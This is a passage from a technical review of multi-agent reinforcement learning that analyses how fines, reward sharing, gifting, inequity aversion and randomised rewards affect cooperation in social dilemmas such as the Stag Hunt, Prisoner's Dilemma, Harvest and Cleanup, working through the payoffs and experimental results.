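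Punishment is also harder to sustain among independent learners, because a punisher loses $c$ immediately, while the target may need many episodes to change its policy. The punisher's learning rule compares actions by the returns that follow them within an episode. Unless the target reacts to a hit before the episode ends, those returns include the loss of $c$ but no benefit from punishing. We therefore expect selfish learners to stop punishing before other agents have learned to avoid being punished.

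Some experiments reward agents for punishing others. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents forage for berries worth 4 points each. One type is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. An agent that hits another with its beam loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. In one condition, the other agents see any agent that eats the poisonous type change colour, and whoever hits that agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

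If an agent is right with probability $q$ that its target has broken the rule, punishing the target earns an average reward of $35q-20$, so it is worthwhile only when $q$ is above 57%. The agents soon stopped punishing players without a mark. Köster and colleagues also found that agents learned to punish and comply faster when the rules also banned a second, harmless berry. The extra violations gave them more practice, so learning depends on how often agents have the opportunity to punish as well as on the reward for punishing.

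Rewarding agents for punishing defectors has limited practical appeal. A designer who can recognise a justified punishment can also recognise the defection that prompted it, and could fine the defector directly. Rewarded punishers also gain from defection, so they have no incentive to deter it.

### A weak fine can be worse than none

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) varied the probability, size and cost of punishment on a 100×100 lattice. Each agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. It learns by tabular Q-learning and chooses its action based on how many agents in its neighbourhood, including itself, cooperated in the previous round. The payoffs are $R=1$, $S=-0.1$, $T=1.1$ and $P=0$. In each round, a cooperator punishes all its defecting neighbours with probability 0.2. For each defector it punishes, the cooperator loses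 $c$ and the defector loses $d$.

Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When punishers lost little of their own payoff by punishing, cooperation rose smoothly with the size of the fine. When they lost a lot, weak fines brought cooperation down to almost zero. When they lost 0.4, cooperation died out with fines of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, but recovered to a high level with fines of 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65.

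The payoffs explain most of this pattern. Averaged over the rounds with and without punishment, greed is $0.1-0.2d$ and fear is $0.1+0.2c$. Below a fine of 0.5 the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperators now pay for punishing on top of being exploited. Above 0.5 it is a Stag Hunt with a threshold of

$$p^* = \frac{0.5+c}{d+c},$$

which is 0.87 at a cost of 0.4 and a fine of 0.63. Cooperation needs neighbourhoods where most agents already cooperate. In the runs that recovered, cooperation first fell, then survived in small clusters that grew and merged. Runs with identical settings could also end in near-total defection if no cluster grew large enough. The formula cannot give the exact tipping point, because it predicts no cooperation at all without punishment, where the Q-learners reached 47%.

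With the fine fixed at 1, Zhao and colleagues raised the cost from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again. Over part of that range, cooperation was higher while the cost was rising than while it was falling, so returning the cost to a level that once supported cooperation may not restore it.

These agents cannot cooperate without also punishing defectors, so they can avoid the reward lost by punishing only if they defect. This helps explain why a fine that took a lot from the punisher and little from the defector reduced cooperation so much. The experiment doesn't test free-riding on punishers, and agents that could cooperate without punishing might have stayed near 47%. Punishment also backfired, though more mildly, among the language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), where costly punishment slightly lowered contributions to a public good, although it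 sustains them among people.

### The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents a fining beam in two five-player grid worlds. Each apple is worth 1 point. When the beam hits, the agent using it loses 1 point and the target loses 50. When it misses, neither loses any points.

In Harvest, an empty square grows a new apple with probability 0.05 per step if there are at least three apples within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one and 0 if there are none. Agents defect by stripping a patch of apples. Cleanup has the same dilemma as OpenCleanup, and each episode starts with too much waste in the water for any apples to grow. Agents defect in Cleanup by staying in the orchard while others clean.

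The fine looks more than large enough to deter defectors. Ignoring later regrowth, an agent that takes one apple too many gains 1 point, so a 2% risk of a hit should deter it. The punisher gives up only one apple's worth of reward. Even so, selfish agents trained with A3C, a policy-gradient method, failed to find good outcomes in either game. The fine can deter agents only if some of them learn to impose it, and they receive no reward for doing so.

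When one of the five agents in Harvest had an altered reward that penalised it for earning less than the others, it learned to fine over-harvesters, and the group began to harvest sustainably. The same alteration did not help in Cleanup, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues explain that Harvest only requires agents to refrain from over-harvesting, which a well-timed fine can teach, while Cleanup requires them to leave the orchard and clean. A fine for staying in the orchard does not make cleaning more attractive, and an agent could avoid the fining beam just as well by hiding.

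In Harvest, the agents gathered many more apples than before, but Hughes and colleagues report that fines removed "huge amounts" of the reward. Each hit subtracts 51 points from the group's total, as much as 51 apples add.

### When the beam becomes a weapon

A beam deters defection only if it hits defectors more often than cooperators. If it hits both equally, it lowers $R$ and $T$ by the same amount, and $S$ and $P$ by the same amount, so greed ($T - R$) and fear ($P - S$) do not change. Agents will hit cooperators and defectors alike if a hit benefits the shooter regardless of what the target has done.

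*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studied twelve independent deep Q-learners in an apple game like Harvest. As in Gathering, agents could tag a rival to remove it from the board, in this case with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps and carried no fine or fee. At first apples were plentiful and the agents learned not to fire. After about 900 episodes they had become so efficient at harvesting that the apples ran out, and they collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random. At about episode 1,500 they began to tag rivals, first when apples were scarce and later when they were abundant.

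Tagging raised the harvest to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were picking apples at any one time. Harvesting was much less sustainable when the beam was disabled. But the beam protected the apples by keeping agents away, whether or not they had overharvested. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents fire, that agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and earned more than they did.

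Taking 50 points from a rival frees no apples, so a selfish agent has less reason to use a fining beam as a weapon. The agent may still gain if the rival learns to avoid the agent's patch. An agent that is penalized for being behind has more reason to use the beam, because fining any agent ahead of it narrows the gap.

A fee can discourage such attacks. In the rough calculation for Gathering, removing a rival for 25 steps gained five apples, so a fee above 5 would make the attack unprofitable. But the fee would also discourage agents from punishing real offenders. The marks in the berry game separate the two cases, because an agent loses 20 points for hitting an innocent agent and gains 15 for hitting an offender. This requires the environment to identify offenders.

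### Adaptive punishment

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents learn what counts as defection. Each agent first trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. During play, the agent treats an action as defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability, and it punishes worse defections more heavily. It also tracks whether the other agent defects less after being punished, and punishes less often if that doesn't happen.

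The rule determines whether agents punish, so they learn only how to act in the game given the resulting costs and fines. This design prevents agents from free-riding on punishers. Tang, Kong and colleagues contrast it with work in which punishment depends on extra support, such as a reputation system or an assumption that punishing brings a reward. They include Dasgupta and Musolesi's *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) in that group.

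The effect of fines is easiest to calculate in a public goods game, where each of five players can contribute 1 point to a pot that is tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so it would gain 0.4 by keeping the point. If each of the other four players fines a defector $d$, contributing is better when $4d$ exceeds 0.4, which means $d$ must exceed 0.1. The points a player loses by punishing others don't affect this threshold, because it loses them whether or not it contributes.

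In practice, the agents needed a larger fine, and the cost did matter. Fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every cost tested, from 0 to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only at costs up to 0.4. Tang, Kong and colleagues suggest that a high cost interferes with learning when the fine is barely large enough.

They then tested four grid worlds, with the cost equal to the fine:

- The Coin Game has two agents on a 5×5 board and the same rewards as Coins, where taking a coin of the partner's colour costs the partner 2 points.
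- In Snowdrift, four agents share an 8×8 board. Clearing a snow pile gives everyone 6 points and costs the agent that clears it 4.
- In Stag Hunt, also with four agents on an 8×8 board, a stag yields 10 shared points and needs at least two hunters. A hare gives 1 point to a lone hunter.
- Foraging has twelve agents on a 10×10 board. Some can take forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently reduces the value of common berries from 3 points to 1.

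Together, the fines are just large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. In Stag Hunt, an agent that catches a hare gains 1 point but loses 1.2 if three other agents each fine it 0.4. In Snowdrift, an agent saves 4 points by leaving the snow to others, but two fines of 2.1 take away 4.2.

The table gives the group's reward from the game, averaged over five runs.

| Game | Fine and cost | Full method | Untrained defection network | Punishment probability fixed at 1 |
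|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 1.1 | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift | 2.1 | 119.62 | 31.80 | 119.46 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.4 | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 0.7 | 439.28 | 60.65 | 438.76 |

With an untrained network, agents punish arbitrary actions and the benefit disappears. Their total reward in the Coin Game is near 0, which is what two agents earn by taking every coin regardless of colour. In Stag Hunt, the total is less than the value of one hare, so the agents seem to have hunted almost nothing. Adjusting the punishment probability made little difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It mattered against a partner that always defects, because an agent with a fixed rule keeps giving up reward to punish a partner that doesn't change its behaviour.

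Most methods that had to learn punishment as an ordinary action did poorly. Independent policy-gradient learners kept taking their partner's coins and hunting hares. D3C, a stronger baseline in which agents learn to mix one another's rewards, also solved the Coin Game, but more slowly, and it did worse than the independent learners in Foraging. Under another method, which rewards punishment backed by group consensus, both agents in the Coin Game learned to punish every action for the bonus and never learned to collect coins.

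The defection network identifies actions that reduce the punisher's reward, which is a weakness because such actions amount to defection in these games but may not in others. For example, when apples are scarce, a rival that harvests sustainably still reduces the punisher's reward by picking an apple.

### What punishment costs the group

The totals for adaptive punishment leave out the fines and the cost of imposing them. The omission may matter little once agents have stopped defecting, but it means the totals don't show how much the group lost before then. Hughes and colleagues counted fines in the collective reward, so their results showed the losses in Harvest.

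In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a pair gains 4 points per encounter by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Each punishment removes $c+d$ points from the pair's total. With the beam's values of 1 and 50, the pair scores higher than under mutual defection only if punishment occurs less than about once in 13 encounters.

Exploring agents can easily exceed that rate. An agent that picks one of two actions at random in 10% of rounds defects by accident in 5% of all rounds. If each accidental defection triggers a punishment, two such agents lose an average of 5.1 points per encounter, more than they gain by cooperating. With a fine of 2 and a cost of 1, they lose only 0.3. Once a fine is large enough to deter deliberate defection, raising it further mostly increases the loss from accidents.

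A bonus of $d$ for every cooperative act produces the same fear and greed as a fine of $d$ for every defection. However, the designer must give two steady cooperators a total of $2d$ in every encounter, while an effective fine is rarely imposed. If the designer can trace harm to a particular agent, compensating the victim avoids both the bonuses and the fines.

These losses matter when fines take away real money or energy, but not when the points are only a training signal. If a designer uses fines only in training, the effect of removing them depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, a pair that has learned to cooperate can continue without fines. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, removing the fine makes greed positive again, so agents that are still learning have a reason to return to defection.

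## Giving agents a share of each other's rewards

Fines work only if someone can recognise defection. A designer can avoid that requirement by changing what each agent tries to maximise. Peysakhovich and Lerer give each agent the objective

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{own reward}+\alpha\times\text{partner's reward}.$$

The prosociality weight $\alpha$ is 0 for a selfish agent, 0.5 for one that counts its own and its partner's rewards equally, and 1 for one that counts only its partner's.

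### What sharing does to the four payoffs

Two players who make the same choice earn the same reward, so sharing leaves $R$ and $P$ alone. It matters only when one player cooperates and the other defects. $S$ becomes $(1-\alpha)S+\alpha T$, and $T$ becomes $(1-\alpha)T+\alpha S$. Fear and greed both fall by $\alpha(T-S)$, which is what a fine of that size on every defection would achieve, and the threshold becomes

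$$p^* = \frac{(P-S)-\alpha(T-S)}{(R-T)+(P-S)}.$$

In the Stag Hunt with $R=4$, $S=-5$, $T=3$ and $P=1$, this threshold is $(6-8\alpha)/7$ if both agents use the same weight $\alpha$. It falls from 0.86 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.29 at $\alpha=0.5$. When $\alpha$ is above 0.75, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does.

The standard Prisoner's Dilemma ($R=3$, $S=0$, $T=4$, $P=1$) needs less. Fear and greed both become $1-4\alpha$, so defection stops paying once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.25.

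When agents weight both rewards equally ($\alpha=0.5$), each maximises half of the pair's total reward, and cooperation is risk-dominant in every Stag Hunt. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns $(R-P)/2$ more than defecting. An untrained pair at the centre of the square therefore learns to cooperate under gradient ascent, however low $S$ is.

Sharing also limits the effect of the growing penalty in Escalation. The trust an agent needs for the next step becomes $(1-\alpha)kL/(1+kL)$, which never exceeds $1-\alpha$ however long the streak gets.

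Because $\alpha$ is a proportion, multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change how much sharing a game needs. Payments of a fixed size, however, have to be adjusted when the payoffs change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, analyse a scheme in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. They calculate that a token must be worth at least the larger of $P-S$ and $(T-R)/3$ for the agents to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard game this minimum is 1 point, and it rises to 10 if the rewards grow tenfold. They also found that a method with learned incentives kept agents cooperating at the original payoffs but failed after a simple rescaling.

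Their alternative, DRIVE, uses differences between rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it was sent. The agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. An agent that exploits its partner therefore ends up with the partner's average reward. If the partner has been exploited all along, the two swap rewards, as they would with $\alpha=1$. Altmann and colleagues prove that the incentives to cooperate remain when rewards are shifted and rescaled, but they do not prove that learning always converges.

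### When only one agent is prosocial

A designer may control just one of the agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in a Stag Hunt with $T \ge P$, raising either player's weight enlarges cooperation's basin of attraction. They also prove that one sufficiently prosocial agent is enough to make mutual cooperation the only outcome. The weight it needs is

$$\bar\alpha = \frac{P-S}{T-S}.$$

Each player now has its own threshold. If both thresholds lie between 0 and 1, players using direct gradient ascent learn to cooperate when their starting probabilities of cooperating add up to more than the sum of the thresholds. The table uses the game with $S=-5$.

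| Weight α | Threshold of a prosocial agent | Basin, one prosocial agent | Basin, two prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 37% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 58% | 99% |
| 0.8 | none, always cooperates | 100% | 100% |

Below $\alpha=0.75$, only the sum of the two agents' weights matters, so one agent at 0.5 has the same effect as two at 0.25. With a single prosocial agent, the basin jumps from 63% to 100% at $\alpha=0.75$. Beyond that point, the prosocial agent learns to cooperate even with a partner who never does, and the partner, eventually facing a reliable cooperator, learns to cooperate too.

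In their one-step experiments ($R=2$, $T=P=1$), Peysakhovich and Lerer compared weights of 0 and 0.5 and found that one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. Direct gradient ascent predicts a fairly small gap between one and two prosocial agents only when the penalty is mild. With zero, one and two prosocial agents, the basins are 50%, 72% and 88% at $S=0$, and 4%, 26% and 63% at $S=-5$.

On the grid, making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but did little in the Markov Stag Hunt (the stag board). The paper's explanation is that in Harvest, once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. On the stag board, accidental joint captures are so rare that even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. If both agents are prosocial, the one that isn't being chased has an extra incentive to join, because its partner's penalty also lowers its own reward.

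The payoffs are consistent with this. With the Harvest payoffs calculated earlier ($R=2n$, $S=0$, $T=n$, $P=n/2$), $\bar\alpha$ is exactly 0.5, so an agent with equal weights loses nothing by waiting even if its partner grabs every young plant. On the stag board, $T$ equals $P$ and $\bar\alpha$ is 1. A weight of 0.5 there only halves the threshold, to 0.17 when the penalty is 1, which is still about four times the rate at which a randomly moving partner is on the stag's square.

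When there are more than two players, the effect of making one agent prosocial depends on its position in the network. Peysakhovich and Lerer arranged five agents in a star, where four outer agents each played the Stag Hunt only with the one in the centre. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

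Sharing did even less in a weak-link game. Each of five players chooses an effort $e_i$ from 0 to 5 and receives

$$A\min_j(e_j)-e_i,$$

so the laziest player determines what everyone gets. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiplier $A$ was high.

If the other four players choose at random, raising effort from 2 to 3 helps only one time in 16, because all four must have chosen at least 3. The extra effort is worthwhile for a selfish agent only if $A$ is above 16, while an agent that gives half its weight to the group's average reward needs $A$ above 9.6. For the last step, from 4 to 5, the thresholds are 1,296 and about 778. Sharing makes wasted effort count for less, but it does not make the other four players more likely to choose high effort at the same time.

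A single prosocial agent can also be exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $\alpha=0.5$, it cooperates with a selfish partner who always defects, so the partner gets 4 and the prosocial agent gets 0. The agent still prefers this outcome, which it values at 2, to mutual defection, which it values at 1. It can also do badly in the Stag Hunt if its partner cannot learn. When the partner hunts half the time whatever happens, an agent with $\alpha=0.5$ keeps hunting in the game with $S=-5$ and averages −0.5, although foraging would earn it 2. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore recommend selfish play with partners that do not adapt. They also mostly avoid weights above 0.5, because an agent with a higher weight may give up its own reward even when this lowers the pair's total reward.

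### Gifts between selfish agents

Agents can also transfer rewards voluntarily. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let each player in a Stag Hunt combine hunting or foraging with an optional gift to its partner. In a one-shot game, giving a gift always leaves the giver worse off than making the same choice without one. No one gives at equilibrium, and the game keeps the same pure-strategy equilibria. Any effect has to come from gifts that agents make while still learning.

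Wang and colleagues calculated that gifts widen the range of starting strategies from which agents learn to hunt together. They then trained pairs of deep Q-networks 1,024 times on each game. The payoffs were $R=2$ and $T=P=1$, with a gift of 10 points. The table gives the share of runs that ended in mutual hunting.

| S | p* | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
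| −6 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Their explanation, that gifts reduce the risk of hunting, is hard to reconcile with the payoffs of a one-shot game. An agent receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift adds the same amount to both options and changes neither fear nor greed. With exact gradients, agents would learn the same way if they threw the 10 points away instead of giving them.

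The larger basin must come from the giver's side. Giving is so expensive that early updates mostly teach agents to stop, and softmax updates then favour whichever of the two no-gift actions is already more common. An agent that starts out hunting a little more than foraging gets a push towards hunting before the losses from lone hunts have had much effect. Deep Q-networks learn differently, but it is suggestive that with gifts the success rate hardly depends on $S$. Transfers of 10 points may simply drown out the differences between the games. (The small drop at $S=-2$ could be chance.)

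Gifts helped less in larger groups. When four agents all played each other at $S=-6$, gifts raised success from 5.1% to 7.4%. Gifts may help more in repeated games, because an agent can respond to its partner's last action and so make its behaviour depend on whether it received a gift.

### How much sharing a game needs

Willis and colleagues measure how much sharing is needed for cooperation. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest share at which every agent still prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. With two players, $s$ is $1-\alpha$, so $s^*$ is 0.75 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.67 in the standard Stag Hunt.

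In the five-player public goods game where the pot triples, a contribution of 1 point returns 0.6 to every player. If each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward, the contributor gains $0.6-s$ after the exchange, so agents contribute if they keep less than 60% of their own rewards.

At the lowest possible level, $1/n$, every agent maximises the group's total reward. This scale doesn't cover some Stag Hunts, because Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if cooperation raises the total whatever the others do. In the game with $S=-5$, a lone cooperator lowers the pair's total from 2 to −2.

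In a grid world, they estimate the level by training agents that have already learned to be selfish. They lower $s$ in stages and continue training for 9,000 episodes at each stage. The estimate is the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any stage. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding. If the agents leave a selfish equilibrium once they share enough, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that level.

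They tested three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments, with five training runs each:

- **Commons Harvest**, with seven agents, has a level between 0.29 and 0.33. The group's total rose from 295 to 540 as $s$ fell across that range.
- **Clean Up**, also with seven agents, has a level between 0.25 and 0.29. The total rose more gradually, from 3,646 at 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25.
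- **Externality Mushrooms**, with five agents, showed no benefit from sharing.

At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent weights its own reward about 2.5 times as much as each other agent's in Commons Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up. When the researchers instead started with agents that had only played alone, the agents learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. As in a Stag Hunt, agents that start fresh can learn to cooperate under conditions where agents that already defect would not.

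In the mushroom game, green mushrooms are a better choice than red ones even for a selfish agent, although the immediate rewards make the game look like a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points split among the others. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones profits later when others eat the extra ones. The agents in the sharing test already tended to eat green mushrooms because they had trained in groups that grew one player at a time. Sharing therefore had little to improve. Selfish agents that trained without this gradual build-up ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of green ones came too late for them to learn about it.

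Sharing can also support a division of labour. In Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got all its reward from its share of everyone else's. If $s$ is 0.29 and the other six agents harvest equally, the cleaner receives about 80% as much as a harvester. It receives this share only if the agents actually transfer their rewards. If the designer merely adds other agents' rewards to the training objective, the cleaner learns the same behaviour but ends up with no apples.

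The same share may not suit agents with different jobs. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe several methods that learn the weights during training instead of fixing them. In their own method, each agent learns how much reward to give to each of the others, and its policy takes these weights as a description of its role. They report a stable division of labour in games of this kind.

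### Partial sharing and a common reward

Guo and colleagues tested whether giving every agent the group's total reward works better than partial sharing. In the *SocialJax* games, they varied how much each agent counted another agent's reward relative to its own. A ratio of 0 means individual rewards and 1 means a common reward. The table shows average returns.

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
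|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

The rewards for individual events roughly predict the result in Coins. An agent that takes its partner's coin gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, so taking the coin stops benefiting the agent when the ratio of the weight on its partner's reward to the weight on its own reaches 0.5. The threshold is one third if the partner would otherwise have collected the coin. Returns were still low at a ratio of 0.25 and had almost reached their maximum at 0.5.

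In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away, any departure from a common reward did considerable harm. In Clean Up, by contrast, the best ratio was 0.5, which matches the estimate by Willis and colleagues, and a common reward produced little more than half as much as that ratio did.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to two problems. With a common reward, an agent struggles to learn which of its actions produced the points (credit assignment), and it can collect rewards while others do the work (the lazy agent problem).

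A simple model shows how much noise shared rewards add to an agent's objective. Suppose the rewards of $n$ agents vary independently with the same variance. If an agent gives each other agent's reward a weight $w$ relative to its own, the variance of its objective is $1+(n-1)w^2$ times that of its own reward. The agent then needs proportionally more episodes to detect an effect on its own reward. With seven agents, it needs 2.5 times as many at a weight of 0.5 and seven times as many with a common reward ($w=1$). A lower weight reduces this noise but makes the benefits of cleaning harder to detect, so an intermediate weight can be best.

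Experiments with teams of drones fit this account. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that drones learned faster and performed better with individual rewards than with a shared one. The paper attributes the difference to it becoming less clear which drones earned the reward as more are added. The gap narrowed when rewards were easy to obtain.

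But large groups do not always need individual credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every language-model agent in a team on one collective signal, without estimating each agent's contribution, and the agents learn their own roles and hierarchy. It also cites earlier results in which independent PPO, trained only on a team reward, matched specialised credit-assignment methods on StarCraft benchmarks. The StarCraft agents shared one network, which probably helped because every agent's experience trained the same policy.

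### Envy and guilt

Agents can instead care about the gaps between their rewards. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of inequity aversion from behavioural economics, in which an agent loses reward both when it is behind others and when it is ahead. With $a$ as the weight on being behind (envy) and $b$ as the weight on being ahead (guilt), agent $i$ receives

$$r_i-\frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0).$$

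Here $e_i$ is a running total of the agent's recent rewards that decays by a fixed proportion at each step. Without it, an agent would seem well off when it picked an apple and badly off one step later.

In a two-player game, guilt lowers greed by $b(T-S)$ and envy raises fear by $a(T-S)$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilt weight above 0.25 therefore produces a Stag Hunt with the threshold

$$p^*=\frac{1+4a}{4a+4b}.$$

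With $b=0.5$ and no envy, it is 0.5. Adding an envy weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.75. Neither motive removes mutual defection as an equilibrium, because two defectors earn the same reward and have nothing to envy or feel guilty about. Mutual defection stops being an equilibrium under prosociality with $\alpha$ above 0.25.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. In the one-step game, those values would only strengthen the case for defection. They can work on a grid because agents there can act on their envy by fining over-harvesters, as one agent did in Harvest, and because small amounts of guilt add up. An agent that is ahead loses a little reward at every step until its lead fades. If the running total keeps 97% of its value per step, a one-point lead over everyone else eventually reduces the agent's reward by about 1.7 points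 at a guilt weight of 0.05.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where a guilty agent can shrink its lead by cleaning so that others get more apples. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt signal, which suggests that guilt helped mainly by giving agents an immediate reason to avoid a distant harm. The benefit also required most of the group to be guilty, because selfish agents exploit a guilty minority.

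Aiming for equal rewards does little to prevent outcomes in which all agents do badly. Guo and colleagues trained agents to aim for a chosen balance between their own reward and the average reward of the others. In Harvest: Open, agents that aimed for equal rewards earned 68, compared with 80 for agents with an individualistic target. In Coins, the equal target raised returns from 12 to 160. The results probably differ because taking a partner's coin immediately makes rewards unequal, while agents that strip an apple patch together have equal rewards throughout.

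*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found that in Harvest, the group reward of inequity-averse agents rose quickly early in training, then fell well below its peak as the agents learned to deplete the apples. Agents with both an altruistic and a fairness motive learned more slowly but kept improving, and their group reward finished at about the level of that early peak.

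Too much altruism also wastes apples. When Guo and colleagues set the target to favour others as much as possible, agents in the Harvest games sometimes left apples for one another that nobody picked. The return in Harvest: Open was then 255, compared with 420 under a common reward.

### When agents have different opportunities

All of these comparisons treat a lower reward as a sign that someone else has taken too much. That inference fails when agents have unequal opportunities. In the Harvest experiment of Demir and colleagues, apples are worth 0.5 to half the agents and 1.5 to the other half. If two agents from different halves each pick ten apples, they earn 5 and 15 for the same behavior. The poorer agent would have to pick 30 apples to earn 15.

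Inequity aversion penalised low-reward agents so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the others collected the remaining apples. A second method, which aimed for equal rewards, gave low-reward agents a reason to attack high-reward ones, because removing a high-reward agent narrows the gap even if that agent has been harvesting sustainably. Both groups used their beams equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time off the board, so low-reward agents were probably targeting them.

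Demir and colleagues correct this by measuring each agent against its own record. They replace $e_i$ with

$$\frac{e_i-e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max}-e_i^{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values the agent has reached so far. They illustrate it with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner gets five extra years for a previous conviction. That prisoner's best outcome, five years, is worse than the other's worst, three years. After the correction, both prisoners' outcomes run from 0 to 1 and the comparison shows who cooperated.

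They also let agents exchange estimates only with agents they could see, and gave more influential agents a stronger social motive. With these changes, both types of agent cooperated in Harvest and the targeted attacks disappeared. In Coins, the agents learned to cooperate faster than with the original methods.

The correction makes behaviour comparable but does not remove the underlying inequality. It also depends on each agent's experience, so an agent that has never done well has a narrow range and can appear to be near its best.

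When agents are unequal, a common reward can leave the low-reward agents with nothing, because the group earns most in this version of Harvest if the high-reward agents pick every apple.

Identical agents can also end up with very unequal rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compared several social motives in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room, where some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave. In the most productive settings, one agent often earned almost nothing, so the researchers judged each method partly by the reward of its worst-off agent. They also gave agents a running record of who had been ahead in past episodes. In Escape Room, the agents then shared the job of pulling the lever instead of leaving it to the same ones every time.

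Their main experiment drops the assumption, made by most methods in this section, that agents can see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then uses the same model to estimate others' rewards from what it sees them do. In Escape Room and Clean Up, these agents matched the returns of agents that saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion in Clean Up, they earned more in total, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much.

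The method worked less well in Commons Harvest, where the large penalty for being hit by a beam dominated the reward model and made its estimates inaccurate. Agents with access to the true rewards collected more reward in total, but almost all of the extra went to a single agent.

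## Choosing and testing reward values

A designer can train agents on different rewards from those used to judge them. Yasir and colleagues' agents learned to hunt under a curriculum that removed the reward for plants in the first stage and restored it later. Other methods choose such temporary rewards automatically or search for permanent ones.

### Training on random rewards

The random payoffs that Tang and colleagues used in the one-step Stag Hunt also work on a board. They write an agent's reward at each step as a weighted sum of events,

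$$r = w_1e_1 + w_2e_2 + \dots,$$

where $e_1$ is 1 if the first event has just happened and 0 otherwise, and $w_1$ is its event reward. The method then has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ sets of weights at random from a fixed range.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each set.
3. Play every pair under the original weights and keep the pair that scores best.
4. Train that pair further under the original weights (fine-tuning).

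Agents that rely on value estimates need an extra stage before fine-tuning, because their estimates still predict returns under the altered rewards. In this stage, Tang and colleagues freeze the policy and retrain only the estimates. They also trained one policy that took the reward weights as an input, but it behaved almost the same whatever the weights were.

The guarantee of at least one cooperating pair, with probability at least $1-0.6^N$, holds only for the first three steps in a one-step Stag Hunt, and only if every starting probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

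The correct figure is slightly lower. When all four payoffs are random, "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable labels, so a pair is as likely to end in mutual cooperation as in mutual defection. But a quarter of the random games have $T>R$ and $S>P$, as in Chicken, and in those games one player ends up cooperating while the other defects. Mutual cooperation therefore has a probability of 3/8 per run under direct gradient ascent, and the chance of at least one success in $N$ runs is $1-0.625^N$. The proof assumes that two players who both start out becoming more cooperative will end up cooperating, which is false in Chicken.

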